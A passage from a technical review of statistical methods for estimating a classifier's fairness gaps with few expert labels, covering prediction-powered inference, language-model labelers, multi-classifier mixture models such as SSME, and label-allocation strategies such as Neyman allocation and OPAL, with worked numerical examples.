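|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 94% | 92% | 2 |
| By automatic labels | 93% | 85% | 8 |
| After one shared correction of 2.2 points | 95.2% | 87.2% | 8 |
| After separate corrections of 1 and 7 points | 94% | 92% | 2 |

A shared correction adds the same number to both groups' estimates, so it cancels out of the difference between them. The auditor would report the 8-point gap from the automatic labels as if it had been corrected, and more labels would not change it. The estimate of overall accuracy would be right, which makes the mistake easy to overlook.

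Any fixed weight λ leaves the estimate unbiased, so an auditor with few labels in group B can estimate λ from group A's labels and use it in both groups. A poor choice of λ makes the estimated gap less precise but doesn't bias it.

### Language models as labelers

Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval Done Right*, applied the method to evaluating AI models. For five image classifiers on ImageNet, the method increased the effective sample size by about 50%, which by the variance formula corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58. For the automatic values, they used each classifier's confidence in its answer as the probability that the answer was right. An auditor can use the audited classifier's scores in the same way, at no cost.

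Their test of language models used 16,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. With GPT-4o mini, a small model, standing in for the human judge, the effective sample size rose by 20% to 25%. With other models, it rose by 20% to 35%. In a third test, on predictions about proteins, the untuned method did worse than using the labels alone, while the tuned method gained about 50%.

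These gains are modest partly because of the factor-of-two limit on judges no more accurate than the model under evaluation. Dorner and colleagues derive this limit by showing that r² can't exceed 0.5 for such judges, so 1/(1 − r²) is at most 2. They also prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same yes-or-no judgments.

The invented audit shows why the limit exists. When the classifier and a language model disagree about a yes-or-no label, exactly one of them is wrong. If the language model makes at least as many mistakes as the classifier, it is wrong in at least half of the disagreements. In the audit, the language model is right in 91% of group B's cases and the classifier in 92%. They disagree on 15% of these cases, and the classifier is wrong in slightly less than half of those. A disagreement therefore gives little indication of whether the classifier made a mistake.

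Dorner and colleagues tested strong models from 2024 as judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. The best possible saving in labels stayed below a factor of two in nearly every case, including some where the judge was stronger than the model it evaluated. The exception was on MMLU, when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers helped somewhat, but the factor still stayed below two when the judge was the weaker model.

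An automatic labeler that often agrees with human experts may not reduce the number of expert labels an audit needs. Suppose a labeler's answers correctly imply that the classifier is right in 92% of group B's cases, but the 8% it counts as mistakes are chosen at random. The labeler still gets the true label right 85% of the time, because 0.92² + 0.08² = 0.85. But the correlation between the mistakes it implies and the classifier's actual mistakes is zero, so the automatic labels are useless. Auditors should ask for this correlation instead of the agreement rate.

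The limit loosens when the labeler is clearly better than the classifier. If the labeler makes only a fraction ε of the classifier's mistakes, Dorner and colleagues' bound rises from 2 to 2/ε. For example, if the labeler is wrong in 2% of group B's cases and the classifier in 8%, each label could in principle be worth up to eight labels. Dorner and colleagues studied the evaluation of the newest models, for which no better judge exists. Many classifiers that need a fairness audit are much simpler, so a strong language model may well be more accurate than they are, at least where the outcome can be read from a document, which excludes outcomes such as whether a loan applicant will repay.

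The limit also covers averages such as accuracy, not ratios such as the TPR. For the TPR, the kind of mistake a labeler makes matters more than how many it makes. The table applies the variance formula to three labelers in group B, each with 80 true labels to correct it:

| Automatic labeler | Accuracy | Effective sample size for the TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes 85% of positives and 93% of negatives | 91% | 127 |
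| Recognizes 60% of positives and all negatives | 92% | 189 |
| Recognizes all negatives, but misses the same positives as the classifier | 96% | 104 |

The labeler that finds only 60% of positives more than doubles the value of the labels, although it is no more accurate than the classifier. It raises no false alarms, so every case it labels positive that the classifier did not flag is a real miss. The most accurate labeler is the least useful because it misses every positive that the classifier misses. This could easily happen if both learned from the same records. An auditor should therefore choose a labeler that uses different information from the classifier, such as later notes in the patient's file, even if it is less accurate overall.

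### When labels are few

The guarantee that tuning never hurts holds only in large samples. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, tested the method with few labels. Their main data set had over 50,000 answers from several language models, with human labels for whether the model had refused the request, and the task was to estimate how often each model refused. For each sample size, they ran 350 trials, each with a small labeled sample and 1,000 unlabeled answers. Compared with the labels-only estimate, the tuned method's error was roughly 30% smaller for some language models and up to 20% larger for others.

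The trouble comes from λ, which the auditor has to estimate from the same few labels. λ is a covariance divided by the variance of the automatic values. If those values are nearly all the same, the divisor is small, and a chance error in the covariance produces a large error in λ. In the refusal data, the method failed for a model whose automatic labels varied half as much as those of a model where it worked. The same could happen in an audit of a classifier for a rare disease, where the automatic label is "negative" for almost everyone.

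Eyre and Madras point out that choosing λ amounts to fitting a regression line to the labeled cases, so they use the usual remedy for unstable regressions. They add a positive constant to the divisor, which pulls λ toward zero, and choose the constant by cross-validation. This version was 10% better than labels alone where the tuned method had been 20% worse. The gain over labels alone was largest at around 20 labels, and with more labels the results converged to those of the ordinary tuned method. Fitting an S-shaped curve instead of a line worked about as well with few labels, but in some cases it became much worse as the labeled sample approached the size of the unlabeled one, unless they scaled the curve down.

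For group B, with its 16 labeled positives, this remedy or a λ taken from group A is safer than the standard formula.

### Recent comparisons and extensions

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared prediction-powered inference with design-based supervised learning, a method from the social sciences. Design-based supervised learning also trains a model to predict the expert's label from the automatic label and other features, then corrects that model's errors on the labeled cases. It allows cases to have unequal chances of being labeled, as long as the researcher knows those chances. The benchmark involved estimating the coefficients of a logistic regression on four collections of texts, using four automatic labelers, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3.

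On average, both methods came closer than expert labels alone to the result a full set of expert labels would have given. Design-based supervised learning was usually the more accurate method, but on a collection of news articles used to study misinformation, it was less accurate than both prediction-powered inference and expert labels alone. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues could not explain why. They used at least 200 expert labels throughout because the corrections became unstable below that number. They estimated regression coefficients rather than a TPR gap, but the corrections may also be unstable for a group with as few labels as group B.

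*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate. An extension lets these rates vary between kinds of output. A fairness audit would similarly need to let them vary between groups, for the same reason that it needs a separate correction for each group.

Some auditors only need to show that a group's error rate is below a limit, such as 10%. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) provides a test for such claims that is valid at any sample size. The test works like repeatedly betting a stake that the error rate is below the limit. It goes through the labeled cases one at a time, and the stake grows when a case supports the claim and shrinks when it doesn't. If the stake reaches 20 times its initial value, the auditor can accept the claim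 with at most a 5% risk of accepting a false one.

The test runs several versions of the bet at once, each giving the automatic labels a different weight from 0 to 1, and gives the most influence to the versions that have done best so far. In a simulated example, the preferred weight settled around 0.9 when the automatic labels were 99% accurate, around 0.5 when they were 90% accurate, and at 0 when they were 70% accurate. Park and colleagues prove that their test needs no more labels on average than either labels alone or the full correction, provided the tolerated risk of a false claim is low enough. The test applies to averages, so it can certify a group's error rate but cannot directly certify a TPR gap.

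When the current audit has no real labels, the mean error of the automatic labels is unknown. Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, estimate it from earlier tasks that have both real and synthetic data. They measure the synthetic result's error in each earlier task, then use those errors to shift and widen the interval for the new task. In one test, a language model imitated respondents to an American election survey. Intervals that treated its answers as real were much too narrow and missed the true averages. Intervals adjusted with the errors from 33 questions in the previous survey contained the true averages 85% of the time, as intended.

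The method requires the new task to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that nothing about it makes a large error more or less likely than before. A hospital group that has audited many similar classifiers with the same language model might be able to argue this. If the new error is equally likely to take any rank among T earlier ones, it falls outside their range with probability 2/(T + 1), so the group would need at least 39 past audits to reach 95% coverage, even with an interval that spans all the earlier errors. The assumption is weakest for the group an auditor worries about most, since a language model may misread the records of a group that earlier audits hardly included.

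## Using several classifiers to infer the missing labels

An auditor can often run more than one classifier on the same cases, such as a competing product, an older version or a model trained for the audit. When two classifiers disagree about a yes-or-no outcome, one of them is wrong, so the pattern of agreement across thousands of unlabeled cases can provide information about error rates that a single classifier's flags can't. Semi-supervised model evaluation (SSME), a method from 2025, combines this information with a few labels and can be surprisingly accurate with only 20 labels. Its weakness is that classifiers often make the same mistakes, which agreement alone can't distinguish from correct answers.

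### Independent raters

Dawid and Skene published the basic model in 1979. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes it as containing the prevalence and, for each rater, how often that rater gives each answer when the true label is positive and when it is negative. The model assumes that the raters are independent given the true label, so if one rater misses a positive case, the others are no more likely than usual to miss it.

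Suppose the auditor runs two more classifiers, C and D, on the 2,000 cases in group B. C has a TPR of 70%, D has a TPR of 90%, and both have an FPR of 10%, but the auditor doesn't know this. If all three classifiers err independently, the counts are:

| Audited classifier | C | D | Cases | Truly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | Flag | 202 | 202 |
| Flag | Flag | – | 30 | 22 |
| Flag | – | Flag | 94 | 86 |
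| Flag | – | – | 74 | 10 |
| – | Flag | Flag | 66 | 50 |
| – | Flag | – | 142 | 6 |
| – | – | Flag | 158 | 22 |
| – | – | – | 1,234 | 2 |

The auditor sees everything but the last column. The eight counts add up to 2,000, so only seven can vary freely, and the model has seven unknowns: the prevalence, three TPRs and three FPRs. If each classifier is better than chance, only one set of values for these unknowns fits the counts.

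To find it, let d be a classifier's TPR minus its FPR. Under independence, the covariance between two classifiers' flags is p(1 − p) times the product of their d values, where p is the prevalence. The counts give covariances of 0.072 (audited and C), 0.096 (audited and D) and 0.0768 (C and D), so for the audited classifier

p(1 − p)d² = 0.072 × 0.096 / 0.0768 = 0.09.

The share of cases that all three classifiers flag then determines p, which is 0.20. That makes d = √(0.09/0.16) = 0.75. With a flag rate of 20%, the FPR must be 5% and the TPR 80%, which matches the true TPR even though the auditor used no labels.

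Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximization to estimate the labels and each rater's error rates together. The method starts from guessed labels, estimates the error rates from them, uses those rates to revise the probability of each label, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates converge.

Suppose that 160 of the 1,234 unflagged cases are also positive. This is the earlier scenario with 240 missed positives, where the true TPR is 57%. All eight counts are the same as before, so the model still estimates a TPR of 80%, and its perfect fit doesn't reveal the error. Labeling 50 of the unflagged cases would show which scenario is true, because about 7 would be positive in this one and almost none in the other.

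*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption for language models because they share training data and methods. Without that assumption, the data generally narrow the error rates to a range instead of a single value.

### Mixtures of one classifier's scores

Welinder, Welling and Perona (2012), in *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration*, used a single classifier but kept its scores. They treat the histogram of scores as a mixture of two curves, one for positives and one for negatives:

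density at score s = p × f₁(s) + (1 − p) × f₀(s).

Each curve has a standard shape, such as a normal or gamma distribution. The software finds the prevalence and the two curves that best fit all the scores. It fits labeled cases with the curve for their own class and unlabeled cases with the mixture. The TPR is then the area under f₁ above the threshold, and the FPR is the corresponding area under f₀.

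With 10 labels, the method closely estimated a pedestrian detector's performance on a public set of images. With 20, it was almost always significantly more accurate than using the labels alone on the data sets Welinder and colleagues tried. They also showed that its estimate was biased for a classifier of handwritten digits, because the classifier's scores didn't follow the assumed shapes.

The method's accuracy depends heavily on the assumed shape. When Shanmugam and colleagues later tested the method with 20 labels on five other tasks, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 13 points, compared with 6 points for estimates from the labels alone. They used truncated normal curves throughout, whereas Welinder and colleagues recommend trying several shapes when little is known about the classifier.

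### Auditing face recognition without identity labels

*Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Bias Benchmarking in Face Recognition* (Chouldechova, Deng and colleagues, 2022) uses the score mixture to audit face verification systems for fairness. A face verification system gives a pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score is high enough. The label is whether both photographs show the same person. This label is hard to obtain because most organizations have no access to identity documents and people are poor at recognizing strangers. Annotators can judge apparent gender or ethnicity more reliably, so the paper assumes that the auditor knows each person's group but no identities.

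Chouldechova and colleagues fitted a separate mixture for each group, which lets the relation between score and outcome differ between groups. They used skewed, heavy-tailed distributions because the fit had to be accurate far out in the tails, where a good system makes its few errors. True matches are rare among all possible pairs, and the method often needed an informative prior on their share.

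To create systems with known faults, they trained models on 28,000 people, 7,000 from each of four ethnic groups, and left out one group at a time. They then compared the label-free estimates with the truth on two collections of photographs:

- On Racial Faces in the Wild, the 89% bands were wide but mostly contained the true error rates. The method correctly found that a system trained without African faces did worse on them.
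- On MORPH, the bands missed the truth. The method overestimated the share of true matches that the systems rejected and underestimated the share of false matches that they accepted. Because these errors were similar across groups, it still found, correctly, that the system trained without African faces recognized women less accurately than men in every ethnic group.

The method failed on MORPH because the two curves were hard to tell apart without labels. The shape of the curves wasn't the problem, since the same curves fitted well when Chouldechova and colleagues supplied all the labels. The gender finding held only because the errors happened to be similar across groups, which an auditor can't check without labels. Even so, the method came much closer to the true rejection rates on MORPH than a version of Bayesian calibration that had 256 labels.

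*A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) reports that label-free accuracy estimates for five commercial cloud services match estimates made with labels. It found lower accuracy for Asian women.

### How SSME works

SSME combines several classifiers, as Dawid and Skene's model does, with full scores, as in a score mixture. It describes each case by all its scores together, so with two classifiers every case is a point on a plane. For a yes-or-no outcome, the steps are:

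1. Replace each score s with its log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)). Scores bunch up near 0 and 1, and a smooth curve fitted to them would spill past those limits. Log-odds have no limits.
2. Give every unlabeled case a starting label, drawn at random with the average of its scores as the chance of a positive.
3. Estimate one density for positives and one for negatives. Each density is a sum of small bumps, one centered on each case, and the height of a bump is the current probability that the case belongs to that class.
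4. Revise the probability that each unlabeled case is positive to p × f₁ / (p × f₁ + (1 − p) × f₀), where f₁ and f₀ are the two densities at that case and p is the current prevalence. Labeled cases keep their true labels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 1,000 rounds.
6. Draw a label for each unlabeled case from its final probability and compute the measure of interest. Do this 500 times and average the results.

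Here is one round with two labeled and three unlabeled cases, which the audited classifier and classifier C have both scored:

| Case | Audited score | C's score | Log-odds | Start | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled positive | 0.88 | 0.73 | 2, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Labeled negative | 0.12 | 0.12 | −2, −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlabeled U | 0.73 | 0.88 | 1, 2 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Unlabeled V | 0.27 | 0.73 | −1, 1 | 0 | 0.32 |
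| Unlabeled W | 0.12 | 0.27 | −2, −1 | 0 | 0.07 |

If all the bumps have the same width, step 4 reduces to a weighted vote among nearby cases. With a width of 2, a case at distance r has weight exp(−r²/8). For case V, the labeled positive has weight 0.32 and U has 0.54, and both currently count as positive. The labeled negative has weight 0.29, W has 0.54 and V itself has 1, and all three currently count as negative. V's new probability of being positive is (0.32 + 0.54) / 2.69, or 0.32.

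The audited classifier gave V a low score, but C's high score puts V near the positives, so V now has a one in three chance of being a missed positive. With a threshold of 0.5, the TPR is 2/2 in a draw where only U is positive and 2/3 in a draw where both U and V are.

The output is an average without an interval. The spread of the 500 draws would be a poor substitute for one because it leaves out error in the densities.

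### Results with 20 labels

Shanmugam and colleagues tested SSME on five yes-or-no tasks, each with seven to nine classifiers. Three tasks used emergency department records, one concerned toxic online comments, and one concerned molecules that might inhibit a coronavirus. With 20 labels and 1,000 unlabeled cases, SSME's error was 5.1 times smaller than the error from using the labels alone, averaged over tasks and four measures. Its accuracy estimates were off by 1.5 points on average, compared with 3.4 for the next-best method.

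These are the average errors in estimated accuracy, in points:

| Task | Labels alone, 20 | SSME, 20 | Labels alone, 100 | SSME, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or intensive care | 5.2 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Return to emergency department | 5.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Hospital admission | 7.3 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Coronavirus inhibition | 6.1 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Toxic comments | 6.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

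SSME's advantage in accuracy shrank from 5.6-fold with 20 labels to 3.0-fold with 50 and 1.6-fold with 100. This is because the labels-only estimates kept improving, while SSME's average error stayed at about 1.5 points (see table). If the labels-only error keeps falling with the square root of the sample size, it will match SSME's at about 250 labels. On the coronavirus task, the labels-only estimates were already more accurate than SSME's with 100 labels.

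Part of the gain with 20 labels comes from the test design. Every labeled sample had to contain at least one positive, but only about 3% of emergency patients return. The classifiers that predict returns flag hardly anyone, so one positive among 20 labels puts their estimated accuracy at 95% or less, when the true figure is 97.7%. An ordinary random sample of 20 would be off by about 3 points on average instead of 5.

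Using several classifiers together reduced the error in estimated accuracy. On toxic comments, the average error was 6.7 points when Shanmugam and colleagues fitted the method to each classifier separately, 4.7 with subsets of two, 3.1 with subsets of three, and 2.3 with all seven.

The averages don't show that, for all seven toxicity classifiers, SSME overestimated both measures of how well scores rank positives above negatives. In the worst case, it estimated one classifier's area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes PPV across thresholds, at 60% when the true value was 40%.

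### One fitted model for every group

Shanmugam and colleagues also ran SSME in the subgroup study of emergency patients in which Bayesian calibration did well. Compared with using the labeled data alone, SSME cut the error by a factor of 5.3 for groups defined by sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age. It was clearly more accurate than Bayesian calibration only for the groups defined by sex.

These figures describe errors in estimates of each group's performance, not of the gap between groups, and they don't cover the TPR. Using labels alone was also a weak baseline in small groups, because when a group had no labeled cases, that method used the performance over all labeled cases.

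SSME fits one model to everyone and then draws labels for each group from it, so two patients with the same scores get the same probability of being positive, whatever their group. With a single classifier, this is the same as using the shared calibration curve, which earlier reduced a true TPR gap of 10 points to 1.3. Adding classifiers lessens the problem because their scores can reveal differences in group B's missed cases.

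The invented audit shows by how much. Suppose classifiers C and D perform equally well in both groups, all errors are independent, and the shared model is based on all 10,000 true labels, with flags as the only information:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True missed positives | 160 | 80 |
| Estimated missed positives | 178 | 62 |
| True TPR | 90% | 80% |
| Estimated TPR | 89% | 84% |

The estimated gap is 5.2 points, about half the true gap. Two good, independent classifiers recover some of the difference between the groups, and better ones would recover more. If C and D were copies of the audited classifier, the estimate would again be 1.3 points.

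Fitting SSME to each group separately, as Chouldechova and colleagues did with their mixtures, removes this bias. But only 4 of 20 random labels in the invented audit would come from group B, and on average fewer than one of those 4 would be positive. Chouldechova and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the groups' curves share a prior.

### Classifiers that share mistakes

Extra classifiers help most when their errors are independent, which they rarely are. In the tests of SSME, the average correlation between classifiers ranged from 0.53 to 0.93. Some of this correlation is harmless, since two good classifiers correlate by both being right. But on the hospital admission task, where the correlation was 0.93, the nine classifiers were right about 74% of the time, and the estimate of their accuracy from Dawid and Skene's model was off by 20 points. The model assumes independence,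 and under that assumption such close agreement implies high accuracy.

SSME was off by only 2 points on the same task. Its densities cover all the scores jointly, so it doesn't have to assume independence. However, the theorem that Shanmugam and colleagues prove for a simplified version does assume it, along with normally distributed log-odds and a prevalence of 50%. The first term of their error bound is proportional to

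√(k / (c²N)),

where k is the number of classifiers, N the number of unlabeled cases and c the distance between the centers of the positive and negative clouds. A copy of an existing classifier raises k without raising c, so it makes the bound worse. An independent classifier reduces this term only if it separates the classes better than the average classifier already in the set.

Today an auditor would probably use language models as the extra classifiers, and several studies have measured how often these make the same mistakes. If k models have an average error correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

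k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten language models acting as judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, one appeared significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 between the judges' errors, which makes nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

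Choosing better or more varied models may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. It also reports that a model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairing models from different families changed the rate of shared errors by less than one point.

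In a fairness audit, the most damaging mistakes are those that all the classifiers make in one group. If every model was trained on records in which doctors underdiagnosed group B, the models may all miss the same patients. The inferred labels would then undercount the missed positives in group B, and the TPR gap would look smaller than it is.

### Clusters that are not the classes

A mixture model splits cases into two clusters with different scores, but those clusters need not be the positives and the negatives. Suppose a disease has a severe form with high scores and a mild form whose scores resemble those of healthy patients. The model may then fit best by separating severe cases from everyone else, which counts most mild cases as negatives and makes the estimated TPR too high. If the mild form is more common in group B, the TPR will be inflated more for that group.

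Labels can prevent this, but SSME gives a labeled case no more weight than an unlabeled one. With 20 labeled and 1,000 unlabeled cases, the labeled cases make up about 2% of the data used to estimate the densities.

Technical choices can also move the split. In the toxic comments data with 50 labels, SSME's error in estimating accuracy was 2.2 points with the standard rule for the width of the bumps and 4.4 to 6.5 points with three alternatives. In an image task with nine classes and 100 labels, its error was 8.0 points, compared with 3.0 for labels alone. A more flexible type of density beat both on the image task but was less accurate than the standard version on every yes-or-no task. An auditor with few labels cannot reliably tell which version to trust.

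### Keeping the information and correcting the errors

Unlike Infairness and prediction-powered inference, SSME is not guaranteed to approach the true gap as more randomly chosen examples are labeled. A larger pool brings it closer to the mixture that best describes the scores, which may not be the one that generated them.

An auditor can still use the extra classifiers within a corrected method. One option is to use their flags or scores as predictors in Infairness. Another is to use SSME's probabilities as the automatic labels in prediction-powered inference, as long as none of the labels used for the correction were also used to fit SSME.

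In group B, adding the flags of classifiers C and D raises R² for the TPR from 20% to 61%. In large samples, 80 labels could then give an estimate as precise as one from up to about 190 labels alone, compared with 99 when only the audited classifier's flag is available. If C and D are near copies of the audited classifier, the auditor loses that gain, but the estimate is still right on average.

Recent extensions differ in whether they use labels. *FUSE* (2026) combines models that check other models' answers, without using any labels. It outperformed both Dawid and Skene's model and a normal mixture, but it is designed to pick out correct answers rather than measure a gap between groups. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* uses some labels and restricts the judge's TPR and FPR to plausible values. This adds a small bias but reduces the variance, especially when labels are scarce.

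Apparently no one has independently replicated SSME. With only 20 labels, it may still be the most accurate option, because a correction based on one or two positives per group would be mostly noise. The auditor can use the estimate to decide where to look first, starting with cases that another classifier flagged but the audited one did not, plus a random sample of cases that no classifier flagged.

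## Choosing which cases to label

An auditor who has not yet spent the labeling budget can often gain more by choosing the right cases to label than by analyzing random ones cleverly. In the invented audit, splitting the 400 labels better between the groups narrows the interval for the TPR gap from ±21 points to ±15, without using the unlabeled pool. Imputing labels from the flag narrowed it only to ±19.

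### How many labels each group should get

A random draw puts about 320 labels in group A and 80 in group B because group A has four times as many cases. That suits an estimate for the whole population, but a gap depends equally on both groups. With n random labels from a group, the variance of its TPR is r(1 − r)/(pn), where r is the TPR and p the prevalence. The variance of the gap is therefore

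0.45/n_A + 0.80/n_B.

Moving one label from A to B raises the first term by about 0.45/n_A² and lowers the second by about 0.80/n_B². At 320 and 80 labels, the reduction is 28 times the increase. The auditor should keep moving labels until the two are equal, which happens when

n_A / n_B = √0.45 / √0.80 = 0.75.

That gives 171 labels to group A and 229 to group B. Statisticians call this rule Neyman allocation. Its result changes little near the best split:

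| Labels in group A | Labels in group B | 95% interval for the TPR gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | 80 | ± 20.9 |
| 240 | 160 | ± 16.3 |
| 200 | 200 | ± 15.5 |
| 171 | 229 | ± 15.3 |
| 80 | 320 | ± 17.7 |

The rule requires the TPRs, which the auditor doesn't know yet, but an equal split is almost as good and doesn't require them. With the best split, 400 labels are as informative about the gap as 745 random ones, and an interval of plus or minus 5 points takes about 3,800 labels instead of 7,000, though these include all 2,000 cases in group B.

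### Where to look within a group

After imputation from the flag, about 95% of the remaining variance in group B's TPR comes from unflagged cases. Neyman allocation applies here too. Each kind of case gets labels in proportion to its share of the group times the standard deviation of one case's contribution:

- Flagged: 0.20 × 1 × √(0.80 × 0.20) = 0.08
- Unflagged: 0.80 × 4 × √(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.70

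The factors 1 and 4 are the weights of flagged and unflagged cases in the TPR, as before. Unflagged cases should get 90% of the labels, or 72 of 80. But a random draw already gives them about 64, so this allocation reduces the variance by only 6%. Only one in 20 unflagged cases is a missed positive, and the flag doesn't identify which ones.

A score that ranks cases by how likely they are to be missed positives helps much more. Suppose 72 of group B's 80 missed positives are among the 200 cases scored just below the threshold, and the other 8 are scattered among the remaining 1,400.

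| Group B | Cases | Positives | Labels in a random draw | Labels in the best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 320 | 16 | 13 |
| Just below the threshold | 200 | 72 | 8 | 32 |
| Other unflagged | 1,400 | 8 | 56 | 35 |

Using the score to impute missing labels makes 80 random labels as precise as about 138 random labels without it. Using the score to choose the 80 cases as well raises that to about 274. The 1,400 low-scoring cases still get more labels than any other row, because even a small error in their rate of positives would considerably change the total number of misses.

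### Weighting the labels back

These labels need the same kind of correction as the earlier sample of 40 flagged and 40 unflagged cases. On average, they contain about 10 flagged positives and 12 missed ones, so the uncorrected TPR would be 47%. To correct this, the auditor weights each labeled case by the inverse of its probability of getting a label. A labeled case just below the threshold counts as 200/32, or about 6 cases, a flagged one as 31, and a low-scoring one as 40. The weighted totals average 320 flagged and 80 missed positives, which gives a TPR of 80% again.

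The same weights work with imputed labels. Let π be a case's labeling probability, m its imputed label, y its true label, and ξ a variable that is 1 if the auditor labels the case and 0 otherwise. The estimated share of positives is the average over all cases of

m + (ξ/π)(y − m).

This is prediction-powered inference with unequal labeling probabilities. Because ξ/π is 1 on average, the imputed labels still cancel out. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, give its variance for N cases as

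(1/N) × (Var(y) + E[(y − m)² (1/π − 1)]).

For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when π, the probability of labeling a case, is proportional to the typical size of the error y − m. If m is the true probability of a positive, that size is √(m(1 − m)), which is largest at m = 0.5. This is the reason for the common advice to label the cases a model is least sure about.

For a TPR, this advice is incomplete, because each error also has to be multiplied by the case's weight in the TPR. In group B, the priorities are:

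| Case | Probability of a positive | Uncertainty, √(m(1 − m)) | Weight in the TPR | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Flagged | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Unflagged | 0.45 | 0.50 | 4 | 1.99 |
| Unflagged | 0.05 | 0.22 | 4 | 0.87 |
| Unflagged | 0.01 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.40 |

An unflagged case that is almost certainly negative (0.05) deserves a label more than a flagged case that is nearly a coin toss (0.55).

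### When a labeling probability is too small

Suppose the auditor trusts the score too much and gives only 2 of the 80 labels to the 1,400 low-scoring cases in group B, which contain half of the 80 missed positives. In 94% of draws, neither labeled case is positive. The estimated TPR is then about 89%, the gap with group A seems to have disappeared, and nothing in the data looks wrong. In the other 6%, one labeled case is positive and counts as 700 missed positives, so the estimate falls to about 30%. The estimated number of misses is right on average, but the estimated TPR is never close to the true value.

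Li and colleagues observed the same weakness in survey data on the 2020 US presidential election. They estimated the share of people who approved of Joe Biden's political messaging, using a model's predictions to decide whom to ask. When the model had little training data, asking the people whose answers it predicted with low confidence gave less precise estimates than asking people at random. Language models pose a similar risk because they are often overconfident, and cases with high-confidence predictions get tiny labeling probabilities.

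Their remedy is to move the labeling probabilities toward a random draw. With u as the probability under a random draw, they use

π^(1−ρ) × u^ρ,

rescaled to fit the budget. Setting ρ = 0 keeps the original plan and ρ = 1 gives a random draw. They choose the ρ that minimizes the variance in the worst case, allowing the model's errors to be larger than estimated by some margin. In their experiments, the result was essentially never worse than either extreme, but they warn that it is sensitive to the chosen margin.

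A simpler safeguard is to assign half of the labels at random and direct the other half. Every case then has at least half the chance of being labeled that it would have under a fully random draw, so no label in group B represents more than 50 cases. With the useful score from the earlier table, this raises the variance by only 12%.

Suppose the score works equally well in group A, with 90% of the missed positives in the tenth of cases just below the threshold. The interval for the gap then changes as follows:

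| Use of 400 labels | 95% interval for the TPR gap, in points |
|---|---|
| Random draw, labels only | ± 21 |
| Best split between groups, labels only | ± 15 |
| The same approach, with labels imputed from the score | ± 12 |
| The same approach, with half the labels directed at likely misses | ± 9 |

The last figure is optimistic because it relies on a large-sample formula, and the labeled low-scoring cases from group B would include fewer than one positive on average.

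### OPAL

Ma and Candès (2026) automate both kinds of allocation in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*. Their method, OPAL (Optimized Policy for Allocation of Labels), targets a comparison between groups directly, instead of estimating each group well and then subtracting.

Their main example is an odds ratio, which compares how common an outcome is in two groups. If a share p of a group is positive, its odds are p/(1 − p), and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. For the logarithm of this ratio, the ideal labeling probability of a case is proportional to

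√(m(1 − m)) / (w × p(1 − p)),

where w is the group's share of all cases. Dividing by w gives the smaller group more labels per case, as in the split between groups A and B. For a TPR gap, the same reasoning gives √(m(1 − m)) × |flag − TPR| / (w × p).

Following this formula case by case would make the plan too sensitive to mistakes in m. OPAL instead fits a smooth curve from a case's uncertainty to its labeling probability, in these steps:

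1. A prediction model gives each unlabeled case a probability m, and m(1 − m) serves as its uncertainty.
2. For each group, the software finds the curve that minimizes the estimated variance of the final comparison, subject to the budget. The curve is a spline, a chain of polynomial pieces, and the problem has a form that standard software can solve exactly.
3. The software decides by lot, with the resulting probabilities, which cases go to the expert. The number of labels meets the budget on average, not exactly.
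4. It computes each group's share of positives with inverse weights and combines the shares into the odds ratio and its interval.

In a sequential version, the auditor labels in batches and updates both the model and the curves after each one.

Ma and Candès tested OPAL on chest X-rays from 19,596 patients, of whom 4,063 were under 40. They used it to estimate the odds ratio for an enlarged heart between younger and older patients, which is 0.265 in the full data. With 10% to 20% of cases labeled, OPAL's effective sample size was nearly three times the number of labels. It did better than both random labeling combined with predictions and labeling in proportion to uncertainty, and its estimates varied less from run to run.

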